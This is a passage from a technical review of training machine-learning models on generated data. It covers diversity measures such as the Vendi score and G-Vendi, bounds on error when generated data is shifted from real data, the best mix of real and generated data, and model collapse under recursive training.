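Six measures reliably reached at least 0.9 for all three properties on simulated points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best on the sentences, averaging 0.88 against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They recommend Graph Entropy for general purposes, followed by the Vendi score.

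Measured diversity also depends on the embedding model. A model built to recognise writing style could not detect differences in topic, as expected, but results also varied among models built to capture meaning. Mean pairwise distance was a good guide to balance with one of them and a poor guide with another. The choice also affects measurements of image diversity. Friedman and Dieng found that the main differences among cat pictures were partly differences of breed when they used embeddings from an image classifier, but were differences in brightness and colour when they compared raw pixels.

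Dataset size also affects the Vendi score, because the score cannot exceed the number of items. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 134.6 for 20,000 generated images and 47.3 for random samples of 100 from the same set. Researchers should therefore compare scores between datasets of the same size.

The same study shows that a high diversity score does not guarantee good performance. Its generated images combined 3D models of drones with backgrounds from an image generator. They had a diversity score of 134.6, more than three times the 39.6 of 3,000 real thermal images. With 100 images from each set, the generated images still scored about twice as high. Yet most detectors trained on the generated images did worse on the real ones than detectors trained on 100 real images. The large version of a detector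 called RF-DETR, for example, scored 0.463 when trained on the generated set and 0.698 when trained on the 100 real images. The exception was Faster R-CNN, an older detector that learned almost nothing from 100 real images.

Liiv and colleagues then cropped the images to the drones, and the difference in diversity almost vanished, with scores of 22.5 for the generated drones and 23.7 for the real ones. Nearly all the extra diversity in the generated images came from their backgrounds, which showed detailed terrain and foliage that a thermal camera would blur together. The generated drones also lacked the uneven heat of real ones. A Vendi score measures only how the items in a set differ from one another, so even random noise can score high. Coverage depends on how the training inputs relate to the inputs the model receives in use, so no score calculated from the training data alone can establish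 it.

### G-Vendi

For some tasks, differences in meaning are the wrong thing to measure. A problem about sharing apples and a problem about splitting a taxi fare have different subjects but may need the same calculation. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, proposed comparing what a model would learn from each example. Their measure, G-Vendi, has four steps:

1. Take a small language model and calculate its loss gradient for each example. The loss is −ln P(answer given question), so it is large when the model finds the correct answer unlikely. The gradient lists how the loss would change with each of the model's internal numbers, and so gives the direction in which training on that example would push the model.
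2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply each gradient by a table of random +1s and −1s. This random projection shortens it from roughly 500 million numbers to 1,024, and very probably keeps the similarities between gradients almost unchanged.
4. Use the dot products of the shortened gradients as similarities, and calculate the Vendi score from them.

The small model in the main experiments was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which needed no extra training.

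The reason for using gradients is an approximation from earlier work on how training examples influence a model. If a model takes one small training step on example z, its loss on a test question z′ falls by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients:

fall in loss on z′ ∝ gradient(z) · gradient(z′)

Two examples with the same gradient therefore teach the model much the same thing. When the test questions are unknown, a dataset whose gradients point in many directions is more likely to contain something useful for each question. But the approximation covers only a single training step, and a full run takes thousands, so only an experiment could show whether G-Vendi predicts anything.

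### More than 300 training runs

Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi on mathematics and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they had a large language model write 1.5 million examples, prompting it with five examples at a time from existing datasets. They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes, from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and trained a model on each. Since the same language model wrote all the examples for a task using the same procedure, their quality should have been similar across subsets.

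Random subsets of one pool all have about the same diversity, so the team had to create the differences. It made some subsets more diverse by sampling evenly from clusters of examples, and others less diverse by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already chosen. Mixtures of subsets had intermediate levels of diversity.

The outcome was average performance on seven out-of-distribution tests per task. One of the mathematics tests, for example, adds irrelevant sentences to school-level problems. The team divided each model's accuracy on a test by that of the same model trained on the whole pool, so that a small gain on a very hard test would count for more. The correlations with this outcome were as follows:

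| Diversity measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy over reasoning skills | 0.81 | not measured |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and its correlation even changed sign between the tasks. The skills measure came close to G-Vendi in mathematics, but it required one large model to list skills and another to label every problem with them. G-Vendi also remained predictive when the team changed the small model. A one-billion-parameter Llama model gave a correlation of 0.91 on the sets of 10,000, while a Qwen model without instruction training gave 0.77.

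Diversity often mattered more than size on the out-of-distribution tests, where models trained on 10,000 diverse examples frequently did better than models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. On in-distribution tests, size mattered more and the correlation with diversity was weaker. This fits the idea that diversity particularly helps under distribution shift. However, Jung and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, so their results do not show how much of the gain exceeds what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

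The team also built two datasets to find out what the measures respond to. Both consisted of mathematics problems that a language model wrote from sample problems and personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. DiverseReason used 10,000 sample problems and only 100 personas. DiversePersona used 100 sample problems and 10,000 personas, so its stories varied more and its reasoning less. With 10,000 training examples from each, the results were:

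| Dataset | Performance on unseen tests | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

A developer who relied on the embedding score would have chosen the worse dataset. With 50,000 examples each, the two datasets had almost the same embedding scores (30.8 and 31.2), but the gap in their performance widened, with scores of 63.5 and 42.1. Adding personas is a popular way to make generated data more varied, but in this case most of the variety was irrelevant to the task.

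These experiments compare diverse and narrow data across 300 subsets, all of them machine-generated. They cannot show whether a human-written dataset with the same G-Vendi score would produce a more or less robust model. A developer also cannot choose between two unrelated datasets just by picking the one with the higher score. Jung and colleagues warn against this because the strong correlation appeared only after they controlled for quality. Wrong answers, for example, might well produce unusual gradients and raise the score of a bad dataset.

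The way the team built the subsets may also have strengthened the correlation. They used clusters of gradients to make some subsets more or less diverse, which guaranteed a wide range of G-Vendi scores. Datasets that developers would actually choose between may differ much less. The team built other subsets from clusters of embeddings, so the comparison with the embedding measures is fairer than it would be with gradient clusters alone.

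Su and colleagues point out that a score can correlate with performance without capturing diversity, if it picks up something else that helps. This could be true of G-Vendi, because a gradient depends on the answer as well as the question, so difficulty or the style of the solutions could affect the score. That hardly matters to a developer who only wants a good predictor, but it does matter to the claim that diversity itself makes models more robust. The comparison of DiverseReason and DiversePersona supports that claim more directly, because the team deliberately changed how varied the sample problems were, though it covers only one pair of datasets.

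### Generating examples for sparse regions

If gradient diversity helps, a developer should be able to improve a dataset by generating examples whose gradients are rare in it. Prismatic Synthesis, a method from Jung and colleagues, does this. It sorts the existing examples into clusters with similar gradients, has a language model write new examples, and keeps only those that fall into the smaller clusters. It then clusters the enlarged dataset again and repeats the process.

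For mathematics, the team started with 94,000 problems and ended with about a million. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote three solutions to each problem, and the team kept the problems on which at least two agreed. It also removed problems that matched test questions, using a language model to identify reworded ones. PrismMath-7B, trained on the resulting data, averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics tests. The best comparable model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged 72.8%, although it had learned from solutions written by a model about 20 times larger than the one used for PrismMath-7B.

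In language inference, a model trained on 515,000 generated examples averaged 74.3% on eight out-of-distribution tests. The same model averaged 66.2% when trained on the best existing mixture of datasets, which was nearly twice as large and partly human-written. Generated data can therefore give better results under distribution shift than partly human-written data, at least for this task. However, the comparison was not matched, because the generator was newer and stronger than the one that produced the machine-written part of the mixture, and it was instructed to write harder problems than the samples.

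A more direct test of diversification compared Prismatic Synthesis with two simpler ways of generating mathematics problems, one using only sample problems and the other adding personas. Personas helped while the datasets had fewer than 5,000 examples, but results from both simpler methods stopped improving between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. Results from Prismatic Synthesis continued to improve beyond that, so the simpler methods levelled off because of the problems they generated.

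### Diversity within groups of examples

Most developers who filter generated data score each example separately and keep the best. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested whether such scores reflect how a whole group of examples affects a model. They built groups with nearly the same average score, drawing some from a single topic cluster and others from as many as 20. They then trained a model with each group and recorded how its loss changed on a small reference set. These changes varied far more than the individual scores did.

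Choosing data by its group effect also gave modestly better models. In an experiment with rephrased web text and groups of 5,120 examples, a small language model averaged 32.0% on eight benchmarks when the researchers chose groups this way, 31.2% when they used individual scores and 30.9% when they chose at random. Most of the advantage came from one reading test, SQuAD, and the advantage on that test disappeared when the groups were twice as large.

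Gradients again proved more informative than embeddings. Jiao and Xiong measured the average squared distance between each example's gradient, gᵢ, and the mean gradient of its group, ḡ:

gradient diversity = (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

Across datasets and group sizes, this measure had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the gap between the real effect of a group of examples and the effect implied by their individual scores. The correlation was at most 0.48 for the Vendi score and at most 0.57 for a compression measure. When examples push a model in different directions, their effects partly cancel out, and scores for single examples cannot reflect that.

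Developers can therefore save computing power by running the group tests only on the groups with the highest gradient diversity. In one trial, testing the fifth of groups that ranked highest on this measure found 75% of the best tenth. Testing a fifth of the groups found 20% when they were picked at random and 44% when they were picked by Vendi score.

High gradient diversity means something different here than in the work on G-Vendi. It identifies groups, good or bad, whose value is hard to judge from their parts. The study also used ordinary benchmarks with no stated distribution shift, so it offers no direct evidence about robustness.

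### An earlier study in which quantity mattered more

Earlier research on images had suggested the opposite. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained image classifiers on various sets of pictures, then trained them further on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test used photographs from cameras absent from the training data. They compared models by effective robustness, using a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

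The number of pretraining pictures mattered most. Models pretrained on 25,000 pictures were much more robust than models without pretraining, while 5,000 pictures made almost no difference. At a fixed number of pictures, greater diversity had no visible effect. Robustness did not change when the pictures covered four times as many classes, with a quarter as many pictures of each, or when each broad class, such as birds, contained 12 kinds instead of 4. Pretraining on inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, although the final task was to recognise animals.

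Pretraining on 150,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion gave about the same robustness as pretraining on the same number of real photographs, but with around a million pictures the generated set did slightly worse. Objects in the generated pictures tended to sit in the centre of uncluttered scenes, so further pictures may have added little new. Pretraining on computer-drawn fractal patterns helped much less than either, but was better than no pretraining.

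The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Ramanujan and colleagues changed diversity by a factor of three or four within already varied photograph collections, and they noted that results would differ in an extreme case, such as repeating one image. Jung and colleagues deliberately made some of their subsets very narrow. They also found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of G-Vendi, so going from 20 to 40 helps about as much as going from 40 to 80. If images behave similarly, losing diversity would do the most damage to datasets that have little of it. This is a guess, because Ramanujan and colleagues counted classes and did not measure the diversity of embeddings or gradients. Their main result may not be general either, since pretraining did not produce the same gain in effective robustness on some other shifts, including one with satellite images.

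## Theory of a single round of training on generated data

Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the pictures a camera takes in use, but only 1% of the pictures in a generated training set. A classifier trained on that set gets 0.5% of new pictures from the same generator wrong. If all its errors are on night scenes, it misclassifies half of them, so its error rate in use can be as high as 5%. This assumes that generated night scenes differ from real ones only in being rarer, and that all labels are correct.

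| Night scenes among generated pictures | Density ratio at night | Highest possible error on real pictures | Highest possible error on real night scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 10% | 100% |
| None | Infinite | 10.45% | 100% |

The density ratio is how common a kind of input is in real data, divided by how common it is in generated data. If it never exceeds some number R, then:

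error on real data ≤ R × error on generated data

No such R exists for the last row of the table. A classifier with a perfect score on generated pictures could still get every real night scene wrong, so the score gives no guarantee about those scenes. The overall error stays near 10% only because night scenes are fairly rare.

### Earlier bounds for a change of source

Bounds of this type are older than modern image generators. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered problems such as a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then has to work for a new user. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is:

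target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here the source is the training data and the target is the data in use. The divergence d reflects how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the chosen type can differ between the two kinds of data, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier of that type can achieve on both. In the night-scene example, ½d is at most 9 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 1%. The bound on real error is then 9.5% plus λ, which is looser than the 5% from the density ratio, but researchers can estimate d from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart.

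If night scenes are rare in the training data, each one can be counted ten times in training. This cannot help if there are none, and it can make the model worse even when there are some. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) showed that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the training inputs give no way to tell the two tasks apart.

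### When the generator covers every real case

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) examines what happens as the generated training set grows. It assumes two classes and the same labelling rule for real and generated inputs. Its results concern excess error, which is a classifier's error minus that of the best possible classifier. Even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

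Their proof for a bounded density ratio is short. Let K be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on generated inputs, a measure of how far the model's label probabilities are from the true ones. Moving to real inputs multiplies this average by at most R, and the excess error is at most the square root of twice the result:

excess error on real data ≤ √(2 × R × K)

With high probability, K is at most a + c/√n, where n is the number of generated examples. The constant a is the mismatch that remains even for the best model of the chosen type, and c grows with the flexibility of that type. The guarantee therefore improves with n at the same rate as it would for real training data, and only the constant is worse.

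The constant can still weaken the guarantee considerably, by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) when R = 10, as in the night-scene example. If a is zero, matching the guarantee for real pictures then takes 100 times as many generated ones, because the limit on K shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is an upper bound, so the number needed in practice may be much smaller. Odunlami and colleagues also proved a slower rate for cases where the density ratio has no maximum but, for example, the average of its square is finite.

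In a simulation that met the conditions, real points lay in a ring and generated points filled a disc that included the ring. The researchers trained small networks on each kind of data 100 times. Median error on real points fell at a similar rate for both. With small training sets, however, the networks trained on generated points varied far more from run to run, because few of those points landed in the ring. The researchers recommend using many more generated examples than one would use if the data were real.

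Developers can rarely verify that the density ratio is bounded. Some image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, build each picture from a relatively short list of random numbers. Their possible outputs form a thin slice of all possible pictures, so they will most likely miss part of the real distribution. This is less clear for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

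### When some real cases are missing

For real inputs outside the generator's range, Odunlami and colleagues proved a negative result. Imagine a classifier that gives the best possible answer wherever generated inputs occur and the opposite answer everywhere else. If the chosen type of model is flexible enough to come within ε of this classifier, then some model of that type has:

- an error on generated data within ε of the best possible;
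- an error on the missing real cases within ε of the worst possible.

If generated and real inputs do not overlap, the second point applies to all real data. More generated examples would not help, because the good and bad classifiers differ only on inputs that the generator never produces.

The result holds even when the generated data looks extremely close to the real data. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the examples in one dataset must move to turn it into the other. Suppose a generator copied real photographs exactly, except that it gave one corner pixel a shade it never has in real photographs. The Wasserstein distance would be tiny, but a flexible classifier could use that pixel to answer correctly on the generated photographs and wrongly on the real ones.

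A limit on how fast the classifier's output can change rules this out. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for input x, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. Let f*(x) be the true log-odds, which are positive when the first class is more likely. A Lipschitz condition caps how much each can change per unit of distance, at L for the classifier and L* for the true log-odds. Every generated input that the classifier gets right then has a safe zone around it with radius:

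r(x) = min(|f(x)| ÷ L, |f*(x)| ÷ L*)

For example, if the score is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5. Inside the safe zone, neither the classifier's answer nor the best answer can switch, so they still agree. It follows that:

excess error on real data ≤ share of real inputs outside every safe zone

A second bound is the sum of a, c/√n and the Wasserstein distance multiplied by a factor that grows with L. It holds even if no real input exactly matches a generated one. Because of the factor, a small Wasserstein distance can give a useful bound for some models but not for others. Lowering L shrinks the Wasserstein term but may increase a, because a classifier that changes too slowly cannot follow the true boundary between classes.

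### A classifier built to fail

The team first tested these results on simple shapes. Real and generated points began in the same disc, with a straight line separating the two classes, and the researchers gradually moved the generated disc away. When it moved across the line, one class disappeared from the training data and error on real points rose steeply to chance. At one displacement, the best runs matched the best possible classifier while the worst did no better than chance. Moving the disc the same distance along the line kept both classes in the training data and did far less damage. Median error stayed well below chance even after the discs stopped overlapping, although results varied widely between runs.

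For a more realistic test, the team took 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A model described each photograph, and image generators made new pictures from the descriptions. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced 10,400 pictures, and HunyuanImage 3.0 produced only 1,000 because it took a lot of compute to run, for a total of 32,200. The generated pictures had roughly the same subjects as the photographs, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of how the generators draw, not the effect of missing subjects.

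A neural network learned to tell the photographs from the generated pictures with almost perfect accuracy. Perfect separation of the two full distributions would mean that they do not overlap. Separation on a finite sample is weaker evidence, and the researchers call it only a proxy. If classifiers of the chosen type can separate the two sources almost perfectly, ½d is close to 100 percentage points, so the 2010 bound allows almost any error on real data.

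The researchers then built the bad classifier by training a network on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated pictures and as high as 99.25% on photographs. A developer who tested it only on generated pictures would have had no reason to reject it.

Networks trained in the ordinary way behaved very differently. The team trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated pictures alone. For each generator, architectures with lower error on generated pictures generally had lower error on photographs too. The squared correlation between the two errors, r², reached 0.92 with Qwen-Image, and a value of 1 would mean an exact linear relationship.

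This is good evidence that a test on generated pictures can help a developer choose between architectures, but it does not mean that error rates on generated pictures and photographs are close. If every network made three times as many errors on photographs as on generated pictures, the correlation would still be perfect. The 90 architectures also ranged from very simple networks to transformers, and a wide range of ability makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

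### Why ordinary training avoids the worst case

The theorem proves that a bad classifier exists but does not show that training will find it. The classifier that was built to fail learned its errors from photographs with false labels, which ordinary training on generated pictures does not include. A network that learns to recognise bears by their outline in generated pictures will probably use the same outline in photographs. To fail as the built classifier did, it would also have to learn to tell whether a picture is generated and reverse its answer if it is not. That extra rule would not improve its fit to the training data, so training would not favour it.

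This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The good and bad classifiers fit the generated data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the preferences for some solutions over others that come from a network's architecture, starting values and training algorithm. They don't explain why these biases work so well, but connect the question to the broader one of why neural networks do much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts.

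Ordinary training can still fail on cases missing from the training data. The disc that moved across the line caused an error rate close to chance, even though no labels were false. A missing class or kind of scene is therefore a more realistic danger than a classifier that reverses its answers on every photograph. A developer needs real test data to detect either problem.

### Finding the best ratio

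Most developers have some real data and want to know how much generated data to add. Ben-David and colleagues had already shown that the best weighting of two sources depends on their divergence, their sizes and the flexibility of the model. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, applied a similar idea to generated data. Their training objective gives weight λ to generated data and 1 − λ to real data (this λ is unrelated to the one in the 2010 bound). In simplified form, their result is:

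expected real error ≲ best achievable error + λξW + (1 − λ)S

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". W is a Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions, and ξ is a scaling factor. S is a penalty for instability, which is how much the trained model would change if one real example were replaced. S falls as λ or the number of real examples increases.

More generated data makes the model more stable but biases it towards the generator's mistakes. Error should therefore fall and then rise as the share of generated data grows. If the generator were perfect, W would be zero and the best λ would be 1. The bound applies only if there are enough real examples and the generator is fairly close to the real distribution.

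For a simpler model, kernel regression, which fits a smooth function to data, Shidani and colleagues derived the best number of generated examples, M, for N real ones:

M ∝ (1 + σ²/D)^(4r/(16r+1)) × N^((12r+1)/(16r+1))

Here σ² is the noise in the real labels, D is the discrepancy between the generator and the true function, and r describes the smoothness of the functions the method can fit. The best number of generated examples rises with label noise and falls as the generator gets worse. With r = 1, it grows only about sixfold when the number of real examples grows tenfold, so the best ratio of generated to real data falls as a developer collects more real data.

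### Brain scans from another source

The theory also covers training data that comes from a different source than the inputs in use. The bound then gains a term:

expected target error ≲ best achievable error + λξW(target, generated) + (1 − λ)ξW(target, real training data) + (1 − λ)S

Generated data is most useful here if it is closer to the target than the available real data is. For example, if a developer needs a model that works at night but has only daytime photographs, imperfect generated night scenes might easily meet this condition.

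Shidani and colleagues tested this by training models to outline damaged areas in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The scans came from two research organisations, MIAC and NeuroRx, whose images differed. In the test with a change of source, the real training scans came from MIAC and the test scans from NeuroRx. A diffusion model trained on other NeuroRx scans produced the generated images, and the researchers used ratios from 0.25 to 8 generated images per real one.

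Adding clean generated images clearly improved performance on NeuroRx scans. The team also made noisier images by stopping the diffusion model at step 300 of 600. Adding more real scans from MIAC helped more than adding these noisy images. In a separate test where all the real scans came from NeuroRx, the predicted U-shaped curve appeared and became sharper as the generated images became noisier.

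The experiment used a generator trained on real NeuroRx scans. A hospital with no scans from its new machine could not train one like it, so the experiment does not show that generated data helps when nobody has data from the target.

Shidani and colleagues recommend between one and two generated examples for each real one, based on the theory and these tests. The formula behind this advice is sensitive to how the data is scaled. In their setup it gave a best ratio of 1.96, close to the observed ratio of 2, but after they rescaled the data to unit variance it gave 0.12. Rescaling is a routine step that adds no information, so a developer should not rely on the exact number.

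The best ratio also differs between tasks. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested thirty ratios for a model that counts branches in plant images. The best was seven generated images per real one, which cut the error from 1.069 to 0.988. Generated images kept helping until the ratio reached about 22 to one. The U-shaped relationship between error and the ratio seems to hold more generally than any particular best ratio.

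When the generator learns from the same real examples as the final model, the generated examples partly repeat information that the model already has. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) accounts for this dependence with a term in its error bound that measures how much the generator's output distribution changes when one real training example is replaced.

### Wrong labels and the order of training

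The results of Odunlami and colleagues assume correct labels, which is optimistic when another model writes the answers. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied the opposite case, in which real and generated inputs have the same distribution but their labels follow different rules. If a fixed share p of a mixed training set is generated, the excess error does not fall to zero however large the set becomes. It levels off at a floor of the following order:

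floor ∝ p² × average squared difference between the two labelling rules

Halving the share of generated data therefore cuts the floor to a quarter. Li and Zou call this "strong model collapse", although it can occur after a single round of training, without repeated training on model output.

The error floor that generated data can cause when mixed with real data disappears if the model trains on the generated data first and the real data second, because enough real examples in the second stage can correct what the model learned in the first. The proof covers only linear models that see each example once, so it supports this order of training but does not guarantee that it works for large neural networks.

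*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) analyzes coverage and label errors together. Generated inputs provide information about the cases that matter in use, but errors in their labels add to the model's error. Depending on the balance between these two effects, the best amount of a given kind of generated data can be zero, limited or unlimited. A developer who adds thousands of generated night scenes may gain nothing if many are labeled wrongly.

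### Shifts in mean and covariance

Some differences between generated and real data matter more than others. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic et al., 2025) distinguishes two. A mean shift changes the average input, as when all generated pictures are slightly too bright. A covariance shift changes how much features vary and how they vary together, as when brightness varies realistically but camera height hardly varies.

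They analysed linear models with many features, trained on real and generated examples together, with the same labelling rule for both. As the number of examples and features grows, the excess error approaches a formula that contains the two covariances but neither mean. With more examples than features, it is:

excess error ≈ (σ²/n) × Tr[(α₁MᵀM + α₂I)⁻¹], where M = Σₛ^½ Σₜ^−½

Σₛ and Σₜ are the covariance matrices of the generated and real inputs, σ² is the label noise, and n is the total number of examples. I is the identity matrix, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and α₁ and α₂ are numbers that depend on the covariances and sample sizes. For a fixed total amount of variation, measured relative to the real data, the error is lowest when the generated covariance is proportional to the real one.

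When the training data include real examples, a difference in means between the real and generated data does not affect the model's error. The difference affects very few of the directions in which inputs can vary, and the model learns to handle those from the real examples. Rezaei and colleagues proved that the means do affect the error of a model trained only on generated data. Generated pictures that are consistently too bright may therefore be harmful only when they replace photographs rather than supplement them.

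The team turned the theory into a selection method. For each class, it repeatedly adds the generated picture that brings the covariance of the selected set closest to that of the real pictures, using features from an existing image model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, they used 200 real pictures and 800 generated ones per class. With pictures from generators that the team had restricted to produce less varied output, the results for a network trained from scratch were:

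| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 44.4% |
| Real plus randomly chosen generated pictures | 49.4% |
| Real plus the best competing selection method | 52.8% |
| Real plus covariance matching | 54.0% |
| Upper bound with more real pictures | 61.1% |

Covariance matching closed more than half of the gap between the first row and the last. Its advantage largely disappeared with pictures from ordinary text-to-image models, where it scored 54.5% against 54.2% for the best competitor. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and on a larger set of ImageNet classes a simpler method did slightly better.

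Unlike the Vendi score, covariance matching compares the generated set with real data, so it would not reward the backgrounds in the drone study merely for being varied. But it selects pictures to match the variation in the available real ones, so if those are all daytime scenes, it would not favor night ones. The tests by Rezaei and colleagues also used pictures from the same distribution as the real training data, so the gains in accuracy are not evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

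## Repeated training on model output

The theory above covers a single round, in which one model generates data and another learns from it. If the second model then generates training data for a third, and so on, small losses can compound into model collapse.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1% of a camera's pictures show snow, and a developer trains an image generator on 100 pictures chosen at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the generator reproduces each kind of scene exactly as often as it occurred in those 100 pictures. The chance that none of them shows snow is:

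0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the 100 pictures include no snow, the generator trained on them never draws it. A second generator trained on the first one's pictures cannot learn to draw snow either, nor can any later one. If the 100 pictures do include snow, its share may be 1%, 2% or more, and the next round again risks losing it, starting from that share. After two rounds, the chance that snow has disappeared is about 53%.

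*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a case with initial probability p eventually disappears with probability 1 − p. If 1% of the original pictures show snow, snow disappears in 99% of training sequences, and in the other 1% every picture eventually shows it. The average share of snow pictures across all sequences stays at 1%, so the average does not reveal the loss.

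Quantities that vary continuously, such as brightness, lose their extremes. Suppose brightness follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that a mean and a variance fully describe. In each round, the developer draws n values from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the fitted mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does:

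average variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, the curve keeps on average 99% of its variance each round, and about 37% after 100 rounds. A value at least three of the original standard deviations from the original mean occurs about once in 370 draws from the original curve, but less than once in a million draws from a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance.

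Estimating the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant across generations but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few increasingly rare training sequences have a very large variance.

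### The original language-model experiment

The term "model collapse" comes from work by Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures.

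The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They continued to a ninth generation and repeated the experiment five times.

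Training only on generated data after the first generation raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. The models were still much better at the task than OPT-125m before any fine-tuning. In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and the degradation was minor. But these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

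Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text so strange that the first model would never have produced it. Given a passage about church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Discouraging repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

Some of the narrowing may have come from the team's use of beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favored common phrasing even before any rare case was lost by chance. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured such effects in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 3,000 questions, trained on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. Over four rounds, the entropy of its answers fell by 60%.

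In theory, training a model on exact samples of its own output should not change it on average, because the expected gradient is zero. Sumit and colleagues' standard procedure differed from this ideal because it trained on every answer twice and excluded the least likely words when sampling. In a single run without these two differences, entropy stayed flat. Self-training therefore does not necessarily make a model narrower on average, but rare cases can still disappear by chance.

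### Replacing or accumulating data

In the main version of the OPT-125m experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested adding the output to the earlier data instead. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), loss on real data grew without limit under replacement but not under accumulation. Schaeffer was also an author of the 2024 study.

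The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose every batch has the same size, and count the squared error in the first estimate of the mean as 1. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds roughly the same amount of new error. If batches accumulate, the batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the data, so it adds only about 1/t² as much:

replacement: 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit

accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

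Accumulation keeps the error from growing indefinitely, but it does not correct the first model. Snow cannot vanish completely if it appears in the original 100 pictures, because those pictures stay in the training data, but accumulated output will not add snow if the original pictures lack it.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. Accumulation is closer to practice, but developers don't always have the resources to train on everything and may use only a sample of the growing pool. Schaeffer and colleagues report that loss seemed to stabilise in this case too, although no proof existed at the time.

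### What counts as collapse

Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the average loss on real data, which might rise slightly, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern the output, which might lose variance, lose rare cases or include things that never occur in real data. Another definition is a change in how much a model improves with more data, which would cover the error floor that Li and Zou analysed.

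Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition used. In one experiment with StyleGAN2, an image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly point out that in a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is a lasting loss of quality but not unlimited deterioration.

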